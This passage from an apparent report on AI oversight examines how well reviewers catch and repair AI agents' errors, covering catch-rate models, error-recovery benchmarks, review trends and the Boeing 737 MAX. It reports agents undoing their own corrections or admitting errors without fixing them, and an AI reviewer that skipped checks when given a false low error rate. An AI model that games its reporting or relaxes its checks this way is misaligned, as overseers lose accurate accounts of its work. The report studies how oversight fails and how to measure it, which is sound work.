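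None of the 95 runs affected outside systems, so the figure of 35 is probably too optimistic for agents that send messages or spend money. Restoring such an agent to an earlier state can even make matters worse. If an agent pays a supplier $1,000 and is then restored to its state before the payment, it has no record of the payment and may pay again.

The paper cites two benchmarks that measure related mistakes. In UndoBench, retrying after a confirmation got lost duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. In LIMBO, frontier models duplicated an action that was still in progress, or whose request had arrived twice, in 56% to 74% of episodes. Attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service could recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. But an agent may word its request differently the second time, and a key derived from the original wording would not match.

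### Whether agents repair errors when told about them

A reviewer who catches an error often sends it back to the agent to fix. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how well this works on 129 errors that AI agents had made on their own in simulated customer service, personal apps and other software tasks. In one kind of error, the agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line and received a message that the change had succeeded.

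For each error, Dokme and colleagues saved the conversation and the state of the software right after it, so that different models could continue from the same point. They tested ten models whose weights are public and two from OpenAI, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol. Each model continued from each error four times: once without help, once with a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, once with the location of the mistake, and once with a repair plan. The exception was the personal apps, on which they did not test the two OpenAI models. The study had 5,760 runs in all.

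A "complete recovery" required the agent to correct the error, leave other protected data intact and finish the task. In customer service, the agent also had to achieve what the simulated user wanted, follow company policy, avoid false claims and tell the user about the error.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol corrected the error | GPT-6.1-sol recovered completely | All models corrected the error | All models recovered completely |
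|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice of a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location of the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

The notice, which resembles a reviewer's rejection without a reason, made almost no difference. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors like these and sends each one back to GPT-6.1-sol with only a notice. About 19% of all the errors would be corrected, and most of those would probably have been corrected anyway. With a repair plan, about 39% would be corrected, but someone would have to write the plan.

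These rates are low partly because some of the errors could not be fixed. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues fixed 57 of the 129 errors and proved that 15 were impossible to fix. They could not determine whether the other 57 were fixable. GPT-6.1-sol faced 37 of the fixable errors and recovered completely from 32% of them without help and 54% with a plan. No model corrected 12 of the 57 fixable errors, whatever help it received.

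An evaluator who scores only task completion would miss much of this damage. In the personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, and in some of them a duplicate payment remained. In one set of tasks, agents with a repair plan corrected the error in 84 runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them.

Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer service user about the error in 74% of runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Telling the user did not always lead to a repair. With a plan, gpt-oss-20b admitted the error in 61% of its customer service runs but never corrected it.

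Dokme and colleagues counted a recovery as complete even if the agent fixed the error without asking the user. They also report a stricter count, which required the agent to explain the error and get the user's agreement first. In repeated runs on fixable errors, GPT-6.1-sol made 32 complete recoveries when given only the error's location, and two of them met the stricter standard. When it was given a repair plan that reminded it to ask, 43 of 44 complete recoveries did. Acting first seems reasonable when an agent is switching off roaming that nobody requested, but a customer might well want to be asked before it tries to reverse a payment.

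Dokme and colleagues went through 30 runs step by step to find when the agent's error could no longer be corrected. In nine runs, that point came as soon as the agent made the error, while in 14 the error was still fixable at the end of the run. Even a slow reviewer could help in those 14 runs, but a reviewer who looks only after the agent has acted deserves no credit in the nine, however fast the review is.

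Dokme and colleagues selected these errors for testing, so the results don't measure how often agents make unrecoverable mistakes. The models usually had to continue from another model's conversation, and GPT-6.1-sol ran with low reasoning effort. Stronger models, or the same model with more time to reason, may do considerably better.

### Corrections that lead to new errors

A successful repair can still leave the user worse off if it leads to another mistake. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* by replaying 300 patient cases to AI systems. At each stage, a system received only the evidence available at that point, recommended tests and treatments, and advised whether to send the patient home.

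When a system made its first serious error, Chen and colleagues continued the case from that point in several ways. In one version, they told the system only that its decision had been rejected and that it should reconsider. In another, they explained the problem, the right action and the reason for it. People with clinical backgrounds judged the results for 150 errors without knowing which feedback the system had received, and senior physicians settled major disagreements.

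| | Rejection only | Explained correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original error gone at the next stage | 24.8% | 73.6% |
| Original error gone, and the next decision defensible and safe | 15.0% | 56.0% |
| New, unrelated and potentially unsafe problem within two stages | 19.7% | 30.2% |

Corrections that included an explanation fixed the original error far more often, but more new problems followed them. Only 39.6% of the errors ended in a safe recovery, meaning the original error was gone, the next decision was at least defensible, and no new unsafe problem appeared within two stages. An evaluator who used 73.6% as the repair rate would count nearly twice as many repairs as ended safely.

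The corrections themselves were rarely at fault. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept following a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Claims unsupported by the latest evidence made up 21% of the new problems after an explained correction and 13% after a rejection. Following outdated corrections can explain only part of the increase, since most of the new problems were of other kinds.

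Many of the new problems also appeared after a simple rejection, so the corrections did not cause all of them. The difference is 10.5 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 19. Judgements of harm were also uncertain. In a pilot study, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors and agreed only slightly better than chance on which ones could cause moderate or severe harm.

This side effect adds $dnL_n$ to the expected loss, where $n$ is the probability that a repair attempt introduces a new error and $L_n$ is the loss from that error. For every 100 errors in the clinical study, explaining the correction removed about 49 more of the original errors than rejection alone did, but added about 10 new problems. If a new problem is as harmful as an original error, the net benefit is about 38 errors, and an evaluator who counted only the repairs would overstate the benefit by more than a quarter.

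## Whether catch rates hold as AI improves and output grows

A catch rate measured this year may overstate next year's rate. Reviewers have less reason to check an AI that makes fewer errors, and less time for each output if it produces more. They may also lose the skills they need to notice errors.

### How much checking is worthwhile

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI drafts and wants to minimize the total time spent, including the time someone spends dealing with any error that gets through.

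Suppose a draft contains an error that would take $\kappa$ minutes to find on average. In the model, the chance of finding it within $V$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-V/\kappa}.$$

If $\kappa$ is 5, the worker finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. Each five minutes of checking finds 63% of the remaining errors, so it finds fewer than the five minutes before.

Let $r$ be the AI's raw error rate, $R$ the minutes it takes to repair an error that the worker finds, and $C$ the minutes lost to one that escapes. The expected total for checking, repairs and escaped errors is

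$$V + r\left[(1 - e^{-V/\kappa})R + e^{-V/\kappa}C\right].$$

One more minute of checking saves about $r(C-R)e^{-V/\kappa}/\kappa$ minutes later on. The worker should continue for as long as this is more than the minute it costs, and should not check at all unless the raw error rate is above

$$r^* = \frac{\kappa}{C-R}.$$

Lijo's example has $\kappa = 5$, $R = 10$ and $C = 600$, so an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the AI makes errors more often than this, the worker should check until only 0.85% of drafts are still wrong. The escape rate is therefore 0.85% whether the AI gets 2% of drafts wrong or 10%. A better AI saves the worker time, but the finished work doesn't improve until the AI's own error rate falls below the threshold.

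The catch rate therefore falls as the AI improves. The last column of the table below shows the escape rate an evaluator would predict by measuring the catch rate when the AI got 10% of drafts wrong and reusing it for better versions.

| AI's raw error rate | Minutes of checking | Catch rate | Escape rate | Escape rate predicted from the old catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 | 92% | 0.85% | 0.85% |
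| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 0.85% | 0.42% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 0.85% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 0.85% | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |

Once the AI's error rate falls to 2%, the evaluator's prediction is only a fifth of the true figure, even though the worker has done nothing wrong.

Making errors easier to find would help more than making them rarer. If links to sources halved the average search time to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the escape rate would both fall to 0.42%.

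Under the model, workers also catch a smaller share of errors when output grows faster than the time available for review. A worker with ten minutes for each draft misses 14% of errors. If the number of drafts doubles and the worker has only five minutes for each, the worker misses 37%. With the same raw error rate, about 5.4 times as many errors would get through, because there are twice as many drafts and the share of errors missed is 2.7 times as large.

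### What the model assumes

Lijo assumes that each draft has at most one important error, that repairs always work, and that the worker raises no false alarms and decides in advance how long to check. If the worker instead stops at the first error found, the escape rate is 0.60% when the AI gets 30% of drafts wrong and 0.84% when it gets 2% wrong, so slightly more errors get through when the AI is better. The escape rate isn't constant with other search curves either.

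The assumption that the worker cares about the full harm from an escaped error is more doubtful, because that harm often falls on somebody else. If a worker treated a ten-hour problem as a one-hour problem, the error rate above which they would find checking worthwhile would rise from 0.85% to 10%, and they would not check an AI that got 9% of its drafts wrong.

The worker also has to know the AI's error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, somebody would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. Any update to the model could make that result outdated.

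Workers who trust the AI too much look more productive than they are. Suppose an AI gets 20% of drafts wrong but the worker believes the figure is 2%. The worker saves about 12 minutes on each draft, but the escape rate rises tenfold to 8.5%, and the total loss is about 33 minutes per draft once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. If the worker instead overestimated the AI's error rate by the same factor, the loss would be only about 7 minutes per draft. Workers could easily come to trust the AI too much by judging it on familiar tasks and then giving it harder ones.

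### A reviewer with the wrong error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short financial briefs that another AI had drafted from company filings, and some of the briefs contained a planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered a whole brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and each missed error as 600, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

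When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always made either no lookups or all nine. It checked nothing in about three-quarters of the briefs at an error rate of 2%, and it checked every line at 10% and above.

In another test, 12 of 40 drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer's instructions correctly gave the error rate as 30%, it caught all 12. When they gave the rate as 3%, the same reviewer, checking the same drafts, made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and caught only three of the wrong figures (25%). As a result, 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error.

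The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so it had not become worse at recognising errors. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with an error. In 26 of those 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

This was a small test of one AI model, with planted errors and costs written into its instructions. It did not test the prediction of a constant escape rate, because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error. Lijo collected no data on people, so the prediction about how human reviewers respond to a better AI remains untested.

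### When errors become rare

There is better evidence that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Lijo's worker catches fewer errors after deciding that long checks are not worthwhile. The people in these experiments were asked to look for a target in every search, but they still missed targets more often when targets were rare. The cause may be inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

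If human reviewers behaved like Wolfe's participants, a fall in the AI's raw error rate from 50% to 1% would raise their miss rate from 7% to about 30%, so the escape rate would fall from 3.5% to 0.3%. An evaluator who assumed the miss rate stayed at 7% would predict 0.07%. In Lijo's model, by contrast, the escape rate would not fall until the AI passed the threshold.

The size of the effect could well be different when people look for false claims in a report instead of shapes in an image. But the effect is not limited to students in a laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking for hazards.

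It is also hard to prevent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt helped people find more rare targets. It added occasional bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also produced more false alarms.

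An organisation could try the same thing with AI output by giving reviewers short practice sessions full of known errors, though reviewers would probably catch a larger share of errors in those sessions than in ordinary work.

### Skills that go unused

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a similar problem in industrial plants, where operators increasingly watched automatic controls instead of running the process. Managers expected them to notice failures and take over.

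Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for people to monitor a system and to take over when it fails. Vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Automatic controls can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

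Operators who rarely run the plant manually also lose the skill to do so. They then have to take over when something has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the work by doing it manually, and that later generations would not have that experience.

If this applies to AI, a catch rate measured on today's reviewers could be too high for their successors. A lawyer who has drafted hundreds of contracts may notice that an AI has left out a standard clause, but a new lawyer who has only reviewed AI drafts has had less chance to learn which clauses belong there.

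Evidence from software development partly supports this concern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of their code and their sense of ownership over it. It also cites a conceptual paper for the claim that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to evaluate and debug its work. But developers can understand one program less well without losing a general skill. A more direct test would measure how well people find errors without AI before and after several months of using it.

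Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly practise running the plant by hand or, where that was impractical, on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. Bainbridge also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would stop trusting it. Organisations that plant too many errors in AI output face the same risk.

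### When extra layers reduce care

Adding another check can also lower the catch rates of the existing ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Engineers' calculations for backup parts assume that adding one part doesn't affect how well the others work, but people may take less care if they expect somebody else to deal with a problem, which Sagan calls "social shirking".

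Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much depends on the strength of this effect. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn compares this with versions in which each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. Applied to reviewers, the three assumptions give these combined catch rates:

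| Reviewers | Each loses 15 points per added reviewer | Each loses 15% of current level | Each loses 5% of current level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Five reviewers are worse than one under Sagan's assumption, but a third or fourth is still useful under the mildest assumption. Bunn thinks the milder versions are more plausible, since sites with many guards evidently don't find that each one becomes useless. He also notes that nobody had public data on the size of the effect. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security force in *How a System Backfires* and found that shirking made added guards less efficient, but that simulation also rests on assumed values.

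Sagan also worries that people take more risks when they believe a backup will protect them. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints his account of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals failed in cold weather. The night before, four senior managers at the rocket booster manufacturer supported a delay until an official reminded them that each joint had a second seal. The cold affected both seals. Other researchers instead explain the decision by pressure to launch or by rules that had made known risks seem normal.

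If a company adds an AI reviewer, its engineers may read code less carefully because the AI has already checked it, and its managers may let AI agents make riskier changes. An evaluator who measured the engineers' catch rate beforehand can't assume it stayed the same.

### Twice as much code, no more reverts

The best evidence against these worries comes from a study by He and colleagues, which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company asked its engineers to double their output with AI. The average number of code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-authored.

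Review changed a great deal over the same period:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The number of reviewers grew by half while the number of changes tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. This heavier workload may explain the decline in human review even if no one shirked, although the growth of AI review is also consistent with Sagan's argument.

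*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds similar declines across 224 organisations involved in AI. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source changes made by a person and an AI together closed without an explicit review.

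The share of the company's changes that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. He and colleagues would expect it to have risen if less human review had let many more serious faults through. They estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all changes rose 1.8-fold. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

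This is good evidence that code quality did not collapse. The company's developers merged a huge amount of AI-written code, and a sharp rise in obvious, damaging faults would probably have led to more reverts. The AI may have made fewer errors, or automated reviewers may have caught enough of them to make up for the lost human review.

But a revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. A steady share of reverts is therefore compatible with very different catch rates, as these invented figures show:

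| | Before | Better AI, weaker review | Same AI, weaker review, fewer faults noticed later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error rate | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Catch rate | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Escape rate | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Escaped errors that the company later reverts | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Changes reverted | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the last column, the faulty share of merged code is twice as large, but the revert rate is the same. Slow-acting faults, such as an unexploited security hole or code that is hard to maintain, are especially likely to be missing from the record. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and maintainability problems, and that rapid growth in the number of changes can make the share that are reverted look smaller.

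The number of bug fixes is less reassuring. With AI use at its April 2026 level, fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than changes overall. He et al. cannot tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones. AI tools also write more regular titles, which makes fixes easier to identify.

Even if the escape rate stays constant, harm increases as output grows. If a company merges twice as many changes and the same share are faulty, it has twice as many faults to find and repair.

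The company could learn more by having engineers closely examine a random sample of merged changes, including those nobody has complained about. This would be a lot of work, since they would need to examine roughly 2,300 changes from each period to reliably detect a rise in the escape rate from 1% to 2%. The company could check whether the catch rate has changed with less work by planting errors before review. About 55 in each period would usually be enough to detect a fall from 75% to 50%.

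## How optimistic assumptions about oversight enter a score

An evaluator who has not measured how well a check works has to assume something about it, and several mildly favourable assumptions can add up to a very misleading score. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 reports, 100 of them contain one error each, and a customer will accept at most 50 faulty reports after review. In this invented example, each row of the table replaces one more favourable assumption with a realistic figure:

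| What the evaluator takes into account | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Reviewers catch and fix everything | 0 |
| In a test with planted wrong figures, they caught 80% | 20 |
| 30 of the 100 errors are omissions, and they catch only 30% of those | 35 |
| They properly repair only 80% of the errors they catch | 48 |
| In daily work, they catch 60% of wrong figures and 20% of omissions | 62 |
| They have time to read only three-quarters of the reports | 71 |

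The AI and its reviewers are the same in every row, but the system meets the customer's limit in the first four rows and fails in the last two.

Evaluators treat review as perfect when they note that a person approves every report and then leave out the errors that person should catch. This assumes a catch rate of 100%, even if the evaluators never state it. READY, by contrast, states its assumed 90% success rate for clinicians, so a hospital can replace it with its own figure.

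Using one catch rate for all errors is misleading when the errors used to measure it are easier to catch than the real ones. For example, an evaluator might test an AI judge that checks medical notes on false statements but not on omissions.

An evaluator who stops tracking an error once a reviewer or a program detects it scores the error as if it had been fixed. This happens when the evaluator counts every escalation to a human as a caught error, or when nobody checks what an AI agent did after a reviewer rejected its work.

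Detection rates from experiments can also be too high for daily work, where errors are usually rarer. Leaving out review time makes the AI look cheaper and can hide the fact that some of its output won't be reviewed. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 reports take 250 hours to review. If the customer has budgeted for only 188 hours, about a quarter of the reports will go unread.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

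Boeing made a similar mistake when it assessed the safety of the 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle between the wings and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS automatically moved the stabilizer, a horizontal surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but if the measured angle stayed high, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

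Boeing had to consider what would happen if MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists four assumptions that Boeing used:

- Pilots would readily recognise the fault and could counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This would not require exceptional skill or strength.
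- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for example by adjusting the stabilizer.
- Trained crews would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models. The assumptions were also consistent with rules and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to approve the design.

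The assumptions lowered the hazard rating. Manufacturers rate a possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how strict the equipment, procedure and training requirements are. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", which means the failure might make the aircraft harder to control or add to the crew's workload.

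Under the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, on the order of one in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. One faulty sensor could set off MCAS, so the design would not have met this standard if its failure had been rated catastrophic.

### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing had pilots try the fault in a flight simulator. The testers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column get heavier and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing said the tests examined how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause.

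But the cause affected what pilots would experience. A sensor that wrongly reported a high angle would also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the aircraft may be about to stall. The crew would also get alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The simulator tests included none of these warnings, so they measured how pilots handled one clear symptom instead of several competing ones. In 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS and had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator, but it did not change the rating.

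Sensor faults then set off MCAS on three flights:

| Flight | Difference between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several nose-down movements, noticed the pattern and switched off the electric trim | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 nose-down movements, but not the last few fully | All 189 people died |
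| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 59° | Apparently switched off the electric trim, then switched it back on | All 157 people died |

The first crew's success shows that pilots could do what Boeing expected, but not that they would do it immediately. When the captain briefly turned the trim back on, the problem returned. After landing, he told an engineer about several of the alerts, but nobody repaired the fault, and the sensors disagreed by the same amount on the next flight.

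Better instructions did not prevent the second accident. In November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to switch off the electric trim for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data suggest they used them. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim seems to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

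The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently, and that none responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots. The NTSB based this on preliminary accident reports, and its chairman told the public that it did not analyse the pilots' actions. The FAA (2020) listed other safety issues when it cleared the aircraft to fly again, including the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands.

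### What changed after the accidents

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. Two would require Boeing and other manufacturers, when they assume that pilots will respond correctly to a fault, to consider every alert that might accompany it and to improve designs, procedures or training where needed. Another asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. Two more asked it to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots and then write those methods into its rules. The last two called for standards for cockpit tools that help pilots decide what to do first, and then a requirement to install the tools.

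The lack of good methods had been known since at least 2002, when a joint study by the FAA and the industry found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design.

Several changes to the 737 MAX left pilots with less to catch. According to AVweb's *737 MAX*, the changes made MCAS use both sensors and limited its nose-down commands and its control over the stabilizer. The FAA also required an alert for when the sensors disagree, and in November 2020 it allowed US airlines to resume flights.

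A law passed the following month, in the U.S. Code under *Pilot training requirements*, requires the manufacturer of a new airliner to show that it has used realistic assumptions about how quickly pilots respond. The manufacturer must base these assumptions on test data, analysis or other technical validation. But this requirement applies only once the FAA has issued further regulations.

The FAA's 2024 guidance asks manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time, and to consider what happens if a crew does not. This makes credit for crew action harder to get than it was under Boeing's assumptions. But the FAA still does not consider it feasible to put a number on the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will never fail to act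 correctly.

AI evaluators can usually do better than this, because measuring how many errors reviewers find in a pile of documents is much easier than measuring how crews behave in a rare emergency. They can also use the FAA's advice that a manufacturer unable to validate an assumption that matters to the result should add a safety margin or show that its conclusion would hold even if the assumption were wrong.

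### GDPval: counting the cost of review

Evaluators of AI have sometimes stated their assumptions about review. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared work by AI models with work by experienced professionals in 44 occupations. For 220 of the tasks, it also estimated how much time a professional could save by using a model.

A simple comparison makes the saving look enormous. A professional needed 404 minutes for the average task, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, which works out to about four and a half minutes. But this comparison leaves out the time it takes to check the model's work and replace it if it is not good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore estimated the average time as

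$$T = M + R + (1-w)H,$$

where $M$ is the model's time, $R$ is the time a professional takes to review the result, $H$ is the time they would take to do the task themselves, and $w$ is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's work. Review took 109 minutes on average. GPT-5 won 39% of the comparisons, so the professional would have to redo the other 61% of tasks:

$$4.5 + 109 + 0.61 \times 404 \approx 360 \text{ minutes}.$$

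This is only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. If the professional instead kept asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one was good enough, the work would be 1.39 times as fast.

| Model | Win rate | Speed gain without review | With review, one attempt | With review, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
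| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-4o looks the fastest if nobody checks its work, but a professional who used it and reviewed the results would take longer than one who worked alone. With these review times, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons to save any time with a single attempt.

Models have improved a great deal since this study, so the table illustrates a method but is not a guide to what AI can save today. If a model won 80% of comparisons and the time figures stayed the same, the work would go about 2.1 times as fast. Even if the model always won, the work would go only 3.6 times as fast, because the professional would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each result.

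### What the formula still assumes

The formula assumes that the professional recognises every result that is not good enough. Suppose they recognise only a share $d$ of them and use the rest. The redo time then becomes $d(1-w)H$, so for GPT-5:

| Inadequate results that the professional recognises | Average time | Speed gain | Tasks that end with an inadequate result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times | 0% |
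| 50% | 237 minutes | 1.7 times | 30% |
| 0% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times | 61% |

Careless reviewers make the model look faster because they redo less of its work. A speed gain therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the quality of the finished work.

Inadequate work would probably be harder to recognise on the job than in the study. The graders saw the model's result alongside the professional's, without labels, while someone using a model at work normally has only the model's result. Even with both results, the graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

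The figure for repeated attempts also depends on using one success rate for easy and hard tasks. GPT-5's gain of 1.39 times comes from treating its average win rate, 39%, as the chance of success for every attempt at any task. Suppose instead that the model succeeds 68% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half. The average is still 39%, but a professional who kept trying until the model succeeded would need about 650 minutes per task instead of 291, and would finish sooner working alone. A sensible person would stop retrying the model on hard tasks much earlier, which would limit the loss.

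Some of the other assumptions make the model look worse than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues did not count the time needed to review a professional's own work, or the chance that this work is inadequate too. They also assumed that the professional starts from scratch after a failure, although correcting the model's draft may well be quicker. They expect review to get faster with practice and later attempts to succeed more often with better prompts. It is therefore unclear whether the formula overstates or understates the overall savings.

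### The cost of rare disasters

Patwardhan and colleagues state that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. In a separate exercise, they asked experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's failures, which were the results that had lost to a professional's. The experts rated about 3% as catastrophic, a category that included giving a wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud or insulting a customer, and roughly another 26% as bad and unfit for use. Nearly half were acceptable but weaker than the professional's work, and in 23% of cases the experts thought the model's result was better.

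Many of the results that the formula counts as failures needing a full redo would therefore have been usable. But even a few catastrophic results could outweigh the savings. If GPT-5 failed on 61% of tasks, about 1.8% of all its results were catastrophic. With one attempt and full review, using GPT-5 saved around $54 per task on average, compared with a professional's cost of $361. If reviewers missed one in ten of the catastrophic results, the saving would disappear if each missed result cost more than about $30,000. This calculation ignores catastrophic mistakes by professionals, which the study did not measure.

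An evaluator could allow for this by adding a term for the expected loss from missed errors. That would require a separate catch rate for catastrophic errors, since a reviewer who spots most formatting mistakes may still approve a wrong diagnosis.

### Varying an assumed rate

An evaluator who can't measure a rate can still show how much the result depends on it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, the simulation of checks on US food assistance, assumes that staff correct 80% of the real errors an AI flags, and that an ordinary check without AI corrects half of the errors in the part of the case it covers. It then varies these and other assumptions one at a time.

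It considers 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) whose payment error rate starts at 6% or more, the level at which they have to pay part of the cost of benefits. The table shows how many would get below 6%:

| Assumption | AI-only review | AI and ordinary review combined |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 | 26 |
| Staff correct 60% of flagged errors | 17 | 24 |
| Staff correct 100% of flagged errors | 21 | 27 |
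| The AI can detect fewer kinds of error | 14 | 25 |
| The AI can detect more kinds of error | 27 | 27 |
| Ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time | 19 | 27 |

The results for AI-only review depend much more on which kinds of error the AI can detect than on how often staff correct the errors it flags. A state considering AI-only review should therefore first find out how many of its errors are visible in the case files.

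The simulation also varies review time. Under the main assumptions, checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes and an ordinary check takes 10 minutes for each part of a case. In the typical jurisdiction that could reach the target either way, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags, or about four times as much if each flag took 10 minutes to check. The combined approach was cheaper in most of these jurisdictions in every scenario, so this conclusion depends less on the assumptions than any single count in the table does.

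Changing one assumption at a time can hide the effect of several being too optimistic at once. Review fixes 64% of the detectable errors under the main assumptions, 48% if either detection or correction falls to 60%, and only 36% if both do. The simulation's reported results do not include this last case. The simulation also assumes throughout that errors are detected and corrected independently of one another, and that 80% of AI flags are real.

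Varying the assumptions doesn't show whether any of them is true. The paper says it is still an open question whether AI can identify these errors reliably enough, and recommends testing this on real case files before running pilots with staff.

### What an evaluator should disclose

An evaluator who credits oversight should give readers enough information to remove the credit or replace it with their own. For the 1,000 reports in the earlier example, a disclosure might look like this:

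| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Errors before any check | 100 in 1,000 reports: 70 wrong figures and 30 omissions |
| Severe errors, counted separately | 4 before review, 2 after |
| Who checks, and how much they read | Two trained analysts, who read 750 of the reports |
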